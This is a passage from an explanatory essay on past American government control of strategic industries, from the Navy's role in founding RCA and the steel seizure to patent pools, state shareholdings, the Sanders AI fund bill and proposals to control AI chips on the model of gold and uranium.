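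GE called off the sale. Hooper later wrote in the magazine Radio Broadcast that Young had come to see it as unpatriotic. Aitken points out that GE also had business reasons, since the Marconi talks had been difficult and few GE executives were still enthusiastic about the deal. The Navy had offered GE a respectable way to withdraw and a possible monopoly.

### The contract nobody signed

Over the next month, GE's lawyers and naval officers drafted a contract. The new company would build an international radio network, and the government would assign it frequencies and try to protect them from interference. GE and the new company could not sell long-distance equipment to anyone without the Navy's written consent. American citizens would always hold at least 80 percent of the votes, and a government representative would attend board meetings without voting. Early drafts gave the company exclusive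 rights, but GE had these removed after talking to McAdoo, by then a lawyer in New York, and his partner, probably because Congress would have objected.

Daniels was in Europe and knew nothing about the contract. His deputy, Franklin D. Roosevelt, was willing to sign it before he returned. But Hooper lost his nerve and cabled his own superior, who told Daniels, and Daniels ordered everyone to wait. Back in Washington in May, Daniels told GE that he disliked the look of a private monopoly and still preferred public ownership. He also wanted to consult Congress first, and he never signed. Howeth criticizes him for failing to support his subordinates. Aitken reasonably asks why Daniels should have supported a policy he had never approved and that contradicted his own.

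GE went ahead anyway, and its representatives spent two months in England persuading British Marconi to sell its shares in the American subsidiary. According to Howeth, the British directors were more willing to sell because they thought Congress might soon ban foreign control of American stations. They sold GE 364,826 shares on 5 September. GE incorporated the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919, and a month later RCA took over American Marconi's business and staff. RCA's directors and officers had to be American citizens, and foreigners could vote no more than 20 percent of its shares. At the board's invitation, Wilson sent Bullard to represent the government at its meetings.

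### What the Navy got

The Navy achieved its main aim of having an American company run the country's overseas radio service, and the government had not paid for it. But the Navy did not keep the alternator out of foreign hands. GE helped install one at British Marconi's station in Wales in 1920 and 1921. Poland and Sweden also got alternators, and engineers in Japan built one from GE's blueprints. Aitken thinks American officials had exaggerated the danger. Marconi had already lost its technical lead, and its relations with the British government were much worse than outsiders assumed.

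RCA also became hard to control. Making the best vacuum tubes required patents held by several owners, so in 1920 the Navy urged GE and the telephone company AT&T to share theirs. They did, and RCA became the only seller of the tubes to the public. It then refused to sell them to competing radio companies, or to shipowners who did not lease its equipment or pay for its maintenance. Hooper protested to Young that a few people at RCA were determined to monopolise radio equipment. Young asked him to be patient. RCA also turned down a licence to more than 140 government patents, because the Navy wanted rights to RCA's patents in return.

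The unsigned contract would have given the Navy some leverage over RCA, although its clauses dealt more with foreign control than with how the company treated American customers. Without it, Bullard could only attend meetings and Hooper could only write letters. Naval officers had helped create a national champion without first deciding who would restrain it once its foreign competitor was gone. RCA relaxed its terms somewhat in 1922 and began licensing other manufacturers more widely in 1927. The Justice Department brought an antitrust suit against RCA and its partners in 1930, and GE and its rival Westinghouse agreed in 1932 to give up their RCA shares.

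### Truman and the steel mills

When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in April 1952, he left the companies' presidents to run them on the government's behalf. In the dispute that led to the seizure, a federal board had recommended a pay rise and the union had accepted it, but the companies refused unless they could raise prices by more than the government would allow.

Truman had other options. A 1947 labour law let him ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days, but he had opposed that law, and the union had already voluntarily postponed the strike for longer than that. Another statute let the government condemn property for defence through the courts, but his lawyers called this too slow. He therefore relied on his general powers as president and commander-in-chief. He told Congress that it could overrule him, but it took no action.

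The Supreme Court's ruling against him is still the main American authority on seizing companies. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had neither. Courts today rely more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorts a president's actions by what Congress has done:

- If Congress has authorized the action, the president is in the strongest position and will usually win in court.
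- If Congress has neither authorized nor refused it, the outcome is uncertain and may depend more on events than on settled law.
- If Congress has opposed the action, openly or by implication, the president wins only if the Constitution gives that power to the president alone.

A seizure without a statute can fall into either of the last two groups, depending on whether Congress has dealt with the same problem in another way. Jackson put the steel seizure in the third group because Congress had passed several laws on taking over property, Truman had followed none of them, and in 1947 Congress had rejected a proposal to allow the seizure of plants in labour disputes. Wilson's takeover of the railways belongs in the first group, because the 1916 law expressly allowed it.

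The steelworkers went on strike for 53 days after the ruling. They settled for roughly the pay the board had recommended, and the companies got a price increase. Some arms production slowed, but the military disaster the administration had predicted did not happen.

The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a large mail-order retailer, shows that a takeover can meet legal challenges and resistance from managers even when the government has a statute to rely on. The company's chairman, Sewell Avery, defied wartime labour rulings, and in April 1944 soldiers carried him out of his Chicago office. The government soon left, but the Army took over company properties in several cities that December. A 1943 law allowed the president to seize facilities that produced materials for the war, but Ward sold clothes and household goods. A district judge ruled that a retailer was not a producer, and an appeals court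 disagreed by two to one. The Army returned the properties in October 1945, before the Supreme Court could decide. Roosevelt had a better legal argument than Truman would have, but Ward's managers refused to cooperate, so the Army had to run stores itself.

### What the Defense Production Act can compel

The Defense Production Act of 1950 gives the president ways to direct companies without taking them over. The original act also let the government requisition property and control wages and prices, but Congress allowed those powers to lapse in 1953.

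A priority order moves a government contract to the front of the queue. Suppose a factory that makes pumps is fully booked until next year, and the Navy places a priority order for 100 pumps by June. The factory must accept the order if it normally supplies such pumps and can meet the deadline, and it must make the Navy's pumps before those of its other customers. It passes the priority on to its suppliers. Customers whose pumps arrive late because of the order cannot win damages. A company that deliberately disobeys risks a fine of up to $10,000, and the people responsible risk up to a year in prison.

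In an allocation, the president divides up scarce materials, services or factory capacity, for example by reserving part of the country's nickel for defence. Before using this power over the general civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government cannot meet defence needs in any other way without serious disruption.

These powers do not transfer shares or title to the government, and officials cannot use them to replace a company's managers. The government still has to pay, and under the current regulations a supplier can refuse a buyer who won't meet its normal prices and terms. Lawyers are less sure whether the act can force a company to make something it has never sold, which was one of the questions raised by the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic in 2026.

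The Pentagon places priority orders routinely, mostly with contractors who expect them. Since 2020, presidents have also used the act well outside military supply:

| Year | Use |
|---|---|
| 2020 | President Trump ordered General Motors to make ventilators, which it was already preparing to do, and pressed meat plants to stay open |
| 2020–2021 | Both administrations gave vaccine makers priority for supplies |
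| 2022 | President Biden gave makers of infant formula priority for ingredients during a shortage |
| 2023 | Biden required developers of the largest AI models to report on their training and safety tests; Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
| 2025 | The Defense Department agreed to support MP Materials, which mines rare earths |

The MP Materials deal used a different part of the act, Title III, which lets the government pay companies to expand production. According to Harrell, the department guaranteed a minimum price for some of the company's output and promised to buy the magnets the company planned to make. Title III lets officials set aside many other legal limits, but they cannot spend money that Congress has not approved.

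The record since 2020 suggests that the act works best where a company already knows how to make the product and mainly needs supplies or money. A priority order can decide who gets the next batch of filters, but it can't quickly create a factory or a skilled workforce.

### Why the companies got their property back

The railway law set a weaker deadline than it seemed to. Control could last until 21 months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty. The Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles, and the United States did not complete a separate peace with Germany until November 1921, so the government could legally have kept the railways until August 1923. Congress instead returned them to their owners in 1920 by passing another law. The deadline still helped, because it put the burden on McAdoo to ask for more time. Congress had also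 declared in the 1918 act that the law was emergency legislation and should not prejudice future policy on ownership.

Compensation mattered for practical as well as constitutional reasons. The rent let railway companies go on paying interest and dividends, so they still had shareholders, creditors and lawyers who wanted the lines back and could lobby for them. The government could give up control in a day because it had hardly changed who did the work. Most of the managers who ran the railways and telephone companies for the government had run them before, and the steel companies' presidents stayed in their jobs in 1952.

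Radio lacked those conditions. The Navy had bought the coastal stations, so there was no private owner to return them to. In 1920 Congress let naval stations carry commercial messages for two years in places without adequate private service. It extended the permission twice and made it permanent in 1927. The Navy did hand back the high-power Marconi stations on 1 March 1920, the same day as the railways, but by then the stations belonged to RCA.

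## Control without takeover: forced patent licensing and government shareholdings

A government can limit a company's power over a technology without replacing its owners or managers. It can make the company license its patents to other firms, or it can become a shareholder and gain votes, profits or both. American officials relied on licensing in the aircraft industry in 1917 and against the telephone company AT&T in 1956. Since 2025 they have mostly taken shares.

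### The aircraft patent pool

The Wright brothers kept their aircraft level by twisting the wings, and their 1906 patent claimed any system that moved the edges of the two wings in opposite directions. Glenn Curtiss, a motorcycle builder who had taken up flying, used hinged flaps instead, and by 1915 every aircraft had them. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909, and Orville, the surviving brother, won in 1914. Curtiss's new lawyer then had him slightly change how the flaps worked, which forced the Wright company to file a new lawsuit, as Bittlingmayer (1988) recounts in *Property Rights, Progress, and the Aircraft Patent Agreement*.

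Orville Wright sold his company, and its successor, Wright-Martin, demanded $1,000 for each plane that other manufacturers built. In 1916 Curtiss received a patent of his own and wanted royalties too. With war approaching, some manufacturers were reluctant to accept government contracts because they feared patent suits.

In January 1917 the secretaries of war and the navy asked for a settlement, and a federal aviation committee then proposed that manufacturers share their patents. According to *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy*, an account on a website about the Wright brothers, the government offered a royalty of 1.25 percent, while Wright-Martin wanted 5 percent. Wright-Martin held out until Congress passed legislation under which the government would have taken the patents and paid compensation. Officials also promised large orders, and both companies received contracts worth millions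 of dollars as soon as they agreed.

The manufacturers set up an association in July 1917 to run the pool. Members could use one another's patents on aircraft structures, about 130 at first, but the agreement did not cover engines or instruments. Each member paid $1,000 to join and $200 for every plane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of the $200, Curtiss received $40, and the association kept $25. Wright-Martin would receive its share until it had collected $2 million or its patent expired. Curtiss would then get $175 a plane until it had also collected $2 million. Both companies had collected the full amount by 1933.

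Members also had to share future patents, normally without payment. An inventor could claim a royalty only for something unusual, such as a radical departure from earlier practice, and three arbitrators decided the claim with no appeal to the courts. Between 1929 and 1935, owners brought 159 patents to the arbitrators, who refused payment for 87 and awarded cash for 51.

Writers disagree about whether the industry had been stuck. *Patent Wars Sidebar*, on the same website, argues that manufacturers had repeatedly told the government they were ready to fill larger orders, that European firms typically paid more than 5 percent for aircraft patents, and that the American military was paying 18 percent on machine guns. These points are a good answer to the charge that Wright-Martin was greedy, but a weaker one to the problem of uncertainty, because a manufacturer that paid Wright-Martin still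 didn't know what Curtiss would charge.

The pool's effect on invention is also disputed. Critics attacked it from the start as an "air trust", according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*, a paper by business historians. In 1972 the Justice Department sued, arguing that a company has less reason to invent if it must share the result with competitors. The next year a department official called the pool "a sort of insurance arrangement against being out innovated by others". The members dissolved the pool under a settlement in 1975. Bittlingmayer doubts that suppressing innovation was its main effect, and thinks private agreements can improve on a patent system that often grants rights too broadly. American aircraft improved greatly during the pool's 58 years, so it didn't stop progress, but nobody can observe how fast they would have improved without it.

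### The AT&T decree of 1956

AT&T was a much larger target. Its companies, known together as the Bell System, controlled 98 percent of the country's long-distance telephone facilities and 85 percent of local ones. They bought all their equipment from an AT&T subsidiary, Western Electric, which made over 90 percent of American telephone equipment. Another subsidiary, Bell Labs, had invented the transistor in 1947. These figures come from *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017).

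In January 1949 the Justice Department sued AT&T and Western Electric for monopolizing telephone equipment. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. It also wanted AT&T to buy equipment through competitive bidding and to license its patents at reasonable royalties.

The Defense Department opposed the Justice Department's antitrust effort to break up AT&T because it depended on Bell Labs, which had developed radar in the Second World War and was doing military research. In 1952 it helped AT&T get the case frozen for the duration of the Korean War. After Eisenhower took office, his attorney general invited AT&T to suggest concessions that would do it "no real injury". AT&T sent a list in June 1954, and the only major item was patent licensing. The secretary of defense wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be contrary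 to the nation's vital interests, and AT&T was not broken up.

The case ended on 24 January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court enters as its judgment. Nobody had testified, and the court had made no finding that AT&T broke the law, as the federal judge Vincent Biunno noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981). The decree had two main parts:

- AT&T had to license all its existing patents free of charge to any applicant, except for RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which already exchanged patents with it. It had to license later patents too, but could charge a reasonable royalty.
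- AT&T could not enter any business other than regulated communications. It had to sell Westrex, which made sound equipment for films and had sales of $16 million in 1955, as the trade magazine Broadcasting Telecasting reported.

The free licences covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3 percent of all American patents then in force. AT&T had previously charged royalties of 1 to 6 percent of a product's net price. Antitrust officials called the decree a major victory, but a House subcommittee concluded in 1959 that it was "devoid of merit" because Western Electric was still the Bell System's exclusive supplier.

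The decree's ban on other businesses became harder to apply as telephones and computers merged. By 1981 the Federal Communications Commission wanted AT&T to sell terminals and data services through a separate subsidiary, but the Justice Department thought the decree forbade this. AT&T had to ask Judge Biunno how the 25-year-old decree applied to products that hadn't existed when the parties wrote it.

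### What the free patents did for innovation

Watzinger and colleagues counted citations to Bell's patents to measure how many later inventions built on them. A new patent had to cite the earlier patents it built on even if the licence was free, so the count remained valid after 1956. They compared 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit with 70,180 patents from other companies, matching each Bell patent to others from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations by 1949.

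The two groups received similar numbers of citations until 1954. The researchers estimate that without the decree, a Bell patent would have received 0.115 citations a year from other companies between 1955 and 1960. It received 0.135, about 17 percent more. That comes to roughly 570 extra citations for the patents published before the lawsuit, or about 940 if all 7,820 patents benefited equally. The effect disappeared around 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published article, values the additional patents at up to $5.8 billion. The upper limit assumes that nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

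Young, small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70 percent of the increase. Their citations rose by 32 percent, against 6 percent for everyone else. Large companies could trade their own patents for a licence from AT&T, but a new firm had little to offer.

The researchers found no increase in innovation in telecommunications, the industry the lawsuit was about, which accounted for about 42 percent of Bell's patents. A competitor could now copy a Bell telephone for free but had almost nobody to sell it to, because Bell's operating companies bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. In the published article, Watzinger and colleagues (2020) still conclude that innovation rose lastingly, but only outside telecommunications. The government sued again in 1974, and that case did end in a break-up.

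The decree also barred AT&T from other industries, which makes the effect of the licences harder to isolate. Small electronics firms had a reason to invest even without free licences, because they knew the largest private company in the world could not enter their market. The study offers a partial test using RCA, General Electric and Westinghouse, which benefited from the ban but already had licences. They did not cite Bell's patents more often after the decree. This suggests that the licences mattered, though these were large companies and most of the effect came from small ones.

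The study's evidence for a broader, lasting effect is weaker. Patent applications rose by about 25 percent more in narrow technology categories that contained a Bell patent than in similar ones that didn't. But the gap began to widen in 1953, before AT&T had proposed any licensing, so part of it may have arisen simply because Bell Labs worked in promising fields.

### Golden shares and state stakes in Europe

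When the British government privatized companies in the 1980s, including Jaguar, Rolls-Royce, the oil company Britoil and the airport operator BAA, it kept golden shares that let it block certain decisions. It did not always use them, and it let BP buy Britoil in 1988 and Ford buy Jaguar in 1989.

European law later restricted these shares. In 2002 the European Court of Justice ruled against France's golden share in the oil company Elf-Aquitaine, because investors could not tell when the government might refuse a purchase. On the same day it upheld Belgium's golden shares in two gas companies. Belgian ministers could object only to particular decisions that threatened energy supplies, and the companies could challenge those objections in court. Britain lost a similar case over BAA the next year.

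R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, uses Europe's experience to argue that even minority stakes bring political control. It calls these stakes golden shares, but its three main examples are ordinary shareholdings.

Renault is the best example of a government using a shareholding to influence a company without taking it over. In 2015 the carmaker's board wanted to keep one vote per share, although a new French law gave long-term shareholders, including the state, double votes. To protect its influence, the government spent about $1.3 billion of public money to raise its stake temporarily from 15 to almost 20 percent, and defeated the board's proposal.

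Airbus suffered from political interference too. Its A380 airliner ran more than two years late, and in 2006 the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. Still, as R Street accepts, Airbus became a real competitor to Boeing, as the governments had wanted.

The argument that state ownership held back Deutsche Telekom is less convincing. R Street blames the German government's remaining stake for slow broadband and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia. But the Norwegian state owns most of Telenor and the Swedish state is the largest shareholder in Telia, so state shareholding alone can't explain why Germany fell behind.

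### The American stakes of 2025

The government obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel through its power to review foreign takeovers. A president can block a purchase that threatens national security, so the agencies that review the purchase can demand conditions. Until 2025 they normally wrote those conditions into a contract. Harrell thinks the statute is broad enough to allow a golden share as well, since the companies could always have abandoned the sale. According to R Street, the administration used the golden share within months to stop U.S. Steel from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois.

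At Intel the government took ordinary shares instead. The Biden administration had awarded the company nearly $8 billion from the Commerce Department and $3 billion from the Defense Department, mainly to build American chip factories, but Intel had fallen behind. In August 2025 the Trump administration sped up the Commerce payments, released Intel from most of its obligations under the Commerce award and took its 9.9 percent stake. It also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. Harrell thinks this probably complied with the letter of the law but violated its spirit, because the government gave up its guarantee of new factories when it took the shares.

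The MP Materials deal also gave the government shares and options worth 15 percent of the company. By August 2026 the government had stakes in as many as thirty companies, as Cameron (2026) notes in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a blog post critical of government shareholdings.

### Senator Sanders's bill

On 18 June 2026, U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which would put half the equity of every major AI company into a public fund. The bill had no official cosponsors when he presented it, according to Fortune (2026).

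The U.S. Senate bill would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI data centres, AI computing equipment, advanced robotics or models trained with at least 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Each company would have to issue new shares to a government fund until the fund held 50 percent. A company with 100 shares would issue another 100, and an investor's 10 percent stake would fall to 5 percent. If the company later gave employees 10 new shares, it would have to issue 10 more to the fund.

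The company would have to do this separately for each class of share, including the shares with extra votes that some founders use to keep control. The fund would receive as many shares of each class as already existed, so it would have exactly half the votes. That is enough to block a proposal that needs a majority but not to pass one alone.

Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and choose its representatives on company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, with the Senate's consent, and no more than four could belong to one party. The fund's representatives could put public safety or workers' welfare ahead of profit without breaching their legal duties to other shareholders. Companies that also have other businesses, such as Google, would have to separate them from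 their AI business, so that the fund owned half of the AI business only. A company that moved abroad would still owe the tax if it was managed and controlled in the United States, according to a summary of the act.

*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026) estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year would give everyone in the country more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

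The source of the cash is less clear. Cameron points out that technology companies pay small dividends, if any, because they reinvest their profits. The fund could sell shares to raise money, but then it would lose votes. If it relied on dividends, the companies would have to pay their other shareholders the same amount, for a total of $700 billion a year. Their shares would also probably be worth less than $7 trillion once investors expected the commissioners to slow the companies down, which Sanders says he wants the public to be able to do.

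### A tax or a taking?

Law professor Ilya Somin argues in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that the plan to take half of the firms' shares violates the Takings Clause. He wrote the piece before the bill's text appeared. He reasons that shares are private property and that taking only half of them is still taking property. The Supreme Court once found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of her roof for cable television equipment. Somin thinks calling the measure a tax would not make it constitutional, because the government could then take half of anyone's house and call that a tax too.

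Thomson Reuters reports that Sanders describes the proposal as a 50 percent tax on stock rather than profits. Calling it a tax matters legally because the Supreme Court held in 1916 that the Fifth Amendment doesn't limit Congress's power to tax, unless a supposed tax is so arbitrary that it is really a confiscation. A supporter could add that investors wouldn't hand over any of their shares, since the companies would issue new ones.

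However, this defence is harder to make because an AI company could pay the tax only in new shares with full voting rights, whereas taxpayers can normally pay in money. That supports Somin's view that control is a large part of what the government would be taking. A tax that companies could pay in cash would be easier to defend, but it would not give the commissioners any votes. Sanders also has to avoid a rule that requires Congress to divide taxes on property among the states by population, which is probably why the bill calls its measure an excise tax on AI "activity".

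The bill's moral argument is that AI companies trained their models on humanity's books, art and code, so the public deserves a return. Somin answers that nearly everything people make draws on earlier knowledge, and that authors whose work a company used illegally should sue for damages. He is right that a public fund would not compensate those authors in particular. But his answer doesn't address people whose writing the companies used legally and who still helped create the value. The bill also compares its fund with Alaska's, which invests oil revenue. Alaska's main oil fields lie under land the state already owned, so the state didn't need to take half of an oil company.

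If the courts agreed with Somin, the government would have to compensate the owners. At Sanders's valuation, that could cost about $7 trillion, more than the federal government collects in a year.

### Small stakes in AI companies

President Trump has also proposed that the government take shares in AI companies, though his administration has not settled on an amount. OpenAI reportedly suggested that it and other large AI companies each give the government a 5 percent stake. Cameron cites a later report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had privately rejected the idea. In October 2026 Trump said only that he might make such a deal.

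R Street objects to even a 5 percent government stake in an AI company. It argues that a government that owns part of a carmaker can protect jobs at a factory, but one that owns part of an AI company could influence the answers people get from AI models. The danger is real, but a 5 percent stake would add only a little to the power officials already have. The Pentagon, for example, threatened Anthropic in February 2026 without owning any of it. Shares become more dangerous when they carry vetoes, or when the shareholder can also withhold a contract or permit the company needs.

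### Access, profits and votes

Forced licensing let more people use the technology. Any applicant could build on Bell's transistor patents after 1956, and an aircraft maker in the pool could put flaps on its planes without fearing a lawsuit from Curtiss. None of the shareholdings widened access. Intel's competitors gained no right to its designs, and under Sanders's bill nobody outside an AI company would gain access to its models. The fund's board members could press for wider access, but the bill doesn't require it.

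Forced licensing works best for patents, because a patent already describes the invention and a competitor needs only permission to use it. An AI company's most valuable knowledge is secret, so a licence would be worth little unless the company also handed over its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which others could then leak or steal. A competitor also needs customers and equipment. A new AI firm with a free licence but no computing power would be much like a telephone maker in 1956 that could use Bell's patents but couldn't connect its telephones to Bell's lines.

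The two methods also give the government different financial interests in competition. Under forced licensing, the government lost almost nothing when a small firm used a free Bell patent to take business from a larger one. A government that owned half of today's AI companies would lose money whenever a newcomer took their customers, at least until the newcomer passed $200 million in sales and had to issue shares to the fund too.

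## Gold and uranium as models for controlling AI chips

Many plans for government control of advanced AI start with the chips used to train it. Supporters usually compare these chips with uranium and rarely mention gold. But in 1933 the American government gave private holders of gold a deadline for handing it in, which is close to what some of the plans propose for chips.

### Why planners single out chips

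Developers need data, algorithms and computing power to train a model. People can copy data and algorithms and send them abroad in seconds, but computing power comes from chips, which somebody has to manufacture, ship, house and cool. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on computing power. Inspectors can detect large training runs, which need big buildings and a lot of electricity. Governments can refuse to license chip sales. Officials can also set numerical limits, because the arithmetic operations in a training run can be counted.

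Very few firms make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the most advanced processors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the special memory that AI chips need. These figures come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. An H100, the Nvidia chip that plans to control AI chips often use as a unit, cost roughly $30,000 in 2025, so anyone who owns hundreds of them is almost certainly an organization.

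A government that wants to track new chips can start at a handful of factories, but the chips those factories have already sold are much harder to find.

### Treating chips like uranium

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to uranium at length and calls on governments to "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium." Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

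They argue that making AI chips, like enriching uranium, takes an intricate industrial process and a lot of money. More computing power generally makes a more capable model, just as more fissionable material can make a bigger explosion. They cite analyses that found a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power that went into a model and its scores on standard tests. Chips are also physical objects, so inspectors can count them.

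Under the proposal, anyone selling high-end chips would need a licence identifying the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Companies with good records could skip the licence if they reported every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras that reveal tampering would confirm that the chips were still there, and officials would supervise the disposal of broken ones. Unlike uranium, a chip can also estimate its own position from the time signals take to reach it from known landmarks. The estimate is accurate enough to identify the country, and the chip can switch itself off if it is in the wrong one.

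Hendrycks and colleagues want these controls to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, which is a narrower purpose than the comparison suggests. They expect the United States and China to restrain each other instead by threatening to sabotage any project that seems about to give one side permanent dominance. American companies would still buy and own chips, so the proposal resembles the later rules on nuclear exports and licensed private fuel much more than the state monopoly of 1946.

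The comparison is weakest on quantity. A bomb needs a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, which good design can reduce only so far because of physical limits. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI. Better algorithms keep reducing the number of operations needed for a given level of ability, so a stock of chips that is harmless this year may not be in three years. The 95 percent correlation describes only how models have compared so far, so we can't use it to determine how much computing a future model will need.

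### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose much stricter controls through a treaty led by the United States and China. They think superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task, could kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods. The treaty would stop that work, possibly for decades, while letting people use existing models.

It would ban any training run of more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

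Article V covers any group of connected or neighbouring chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Within 120 days, each government would have to find all such clusters in its territory, bring them into declared sites and give an international body a register of their locations, types and serial numbers. It would then have to update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction.

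The owners could keep their chips. Large data centres would stay where they are and be monitored. Clusters of fewer than 1,000 chips would move to larger sites, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Governments could also offer to buy chips or subsidize the electricity of owners who cooperated.

Article V differs from both historical models, in which the government took title to the gold and fissionable material. A company would keep title to its chips, and often custody too, but could no longer freely decide how to use them.

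Scher and colleagues list precedents for each article but caution that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective." For Article V they cite the warship inventories of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, the hundreds of inspections under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arms, and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. These examples show that rival governments have accepted counting and inspection. They are weaker evidence of whether inspectors can find everything, because the START inspectors were looking for missiles and bombers, while a server with eight H100s fits in the back of a car.

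### Sixteen chips and $100 in gold

The limit of 16 chips follows from the limits on training. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training in which the chips do useful work half the time, so each chip averages about 989 trillion operations a second. At that rate, 16 chips perform 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second and need about 7.3 days for 10<sup>22</sup> operations, or about two years for 10<sup>24</sup>.

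Larger clusters are much faster, but they are also easier to find:

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10<sup>22</sup> operations | Time for 10<sup>24</sup> operations | When the authors expect governments to have registered such clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | About 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 100 |
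| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

Article V thus sets a deadline that its own drafters don't expect governments to meet in full. Clusters just above the limit would be illegal outside declared sites after 120 days, but officials might need another 20 months to find them all. They would use sales records, interviews with technicians, informers and undercover purchases. In 1933, too, federal agents were still visiting listed gold holders months after the deadline.

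The limit also works less well for existing models than for new ones. The draft bans further training of an existing model beyond 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Sixteen chips, or two eight-chip servers, could reach that total in 73 days, so their owner could break the rule without having to declare the hardware.

The $100 gold allowance of 1933 served the same purpose as the 16-chip limit, which is to let officials ignore people who hold very little. But sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any individual would cross the chip limit, and nobody would do so by accident.

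Small holdings of chips are riskier than small holdings of gold, however, because people can combine chips to run larger computations. A thousand people who each held $100 in gold kept $100,000 out of the Federal Reserve whether or not they pooled their coins. But if a thousand people with 16 chips each could connect them well enough, their 16,000 chips could carry out 10<sup>24</sup> operations in less than a day. Article V therefore forbids owners to network or gather exempt chips, or to rotate them between sites to avoid monitoring.

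The exemption would also have to shrink if algorithms kept improving. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by two-thirds each year. To keep the same margin of safety, governments would have to lower the limit from 16 chips to about five after one year, about two after two years, and less than one after three, which would end the exemption for small owners. This is the main reason the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI more capable.

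The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, uses eight chips as its example of a limit. Its page *But you’re advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips* acknowledges that people would lose something, but argues that a limit set too low hampers a few interesting projects, while one set too high means that everyone dies. Anyone who accepts that estimate of the danger will find it hard to object to a low limit, but the argument gives readers who think extinction unlikely little reason to prefer eight chips to 800.

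### Who cites the gold order

Bitcoin's supporters often cite Roosevelt's 1933 gold order as a warning. Many have feared a repeat since the currency's earliest days and debated it at length on early Bitcoin forums, according to *Privacy, Executive Order 6102 & Bitcoin* (Lubka, 2024). They worry that a government that once collected gold could also collect a digital asset that competes with its money.

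The libertarian lawyer Kinsella, in *Bitcoin Confiscation vs. Gold Confiscation*, draws a more reassuring conclusion from the same order. He points out that the government paid the official rate for the gold. Bitcoin has no official rate, so he argues that the Fifth Amendment would make the government pay the market price. He supposes that Americans own a fifth of all bitcoins and that officials act only once all bitcoins together are worth $20 trillion to $200 trillion. Compensation would then cost $4 trillion to $40 trillion, which he thinks no government could afford.

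The gold cases give owners less protection than this, because the Supreme Court measured Nortz's loss only by what he could still lawfully have done with gold. A government could try the same approach with Bitcoin by banning sales before seizing any, or it could ban sales without seizing any.

Kinsella's point about cost also applies to chips. At 2025 prices, the 100,000 H100s in a single data centre would cost about $3 billion. A government that leaves chips in private ownership avoids most of that expense, although it might still face claims that its restrictions had gone too far.

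Writers on AI chips hardly seem to use the gold order, and it doesn't appear among the precedents for Article V. For American law, Scher and colleagues cite the Takings Clause instead, but they don't explain how it would apply to a scheme that mostly leaves ownership unchanged.

The 1933 gold order is a more useful example than the nuclear monopoly of how to collect a valuable good from many private owners, because there was so little private nuclear material to collect. It is a poor model in other respects. The order dealt with a run on the currency, and the Treasury's later profit makes it unattractive to anyone who wants owners to cooperate. It was also a domestic measure, while a chip treaty has to convince a foreign rival that nobody is cheating.

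### Gold, uranium and chips compared

| | Gold in 1933 | Fissionable material in 1945 | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holders | Millions of Americans | In the United States, practically only the army | A few large data centres have most of the capacity, but there are many small owners |
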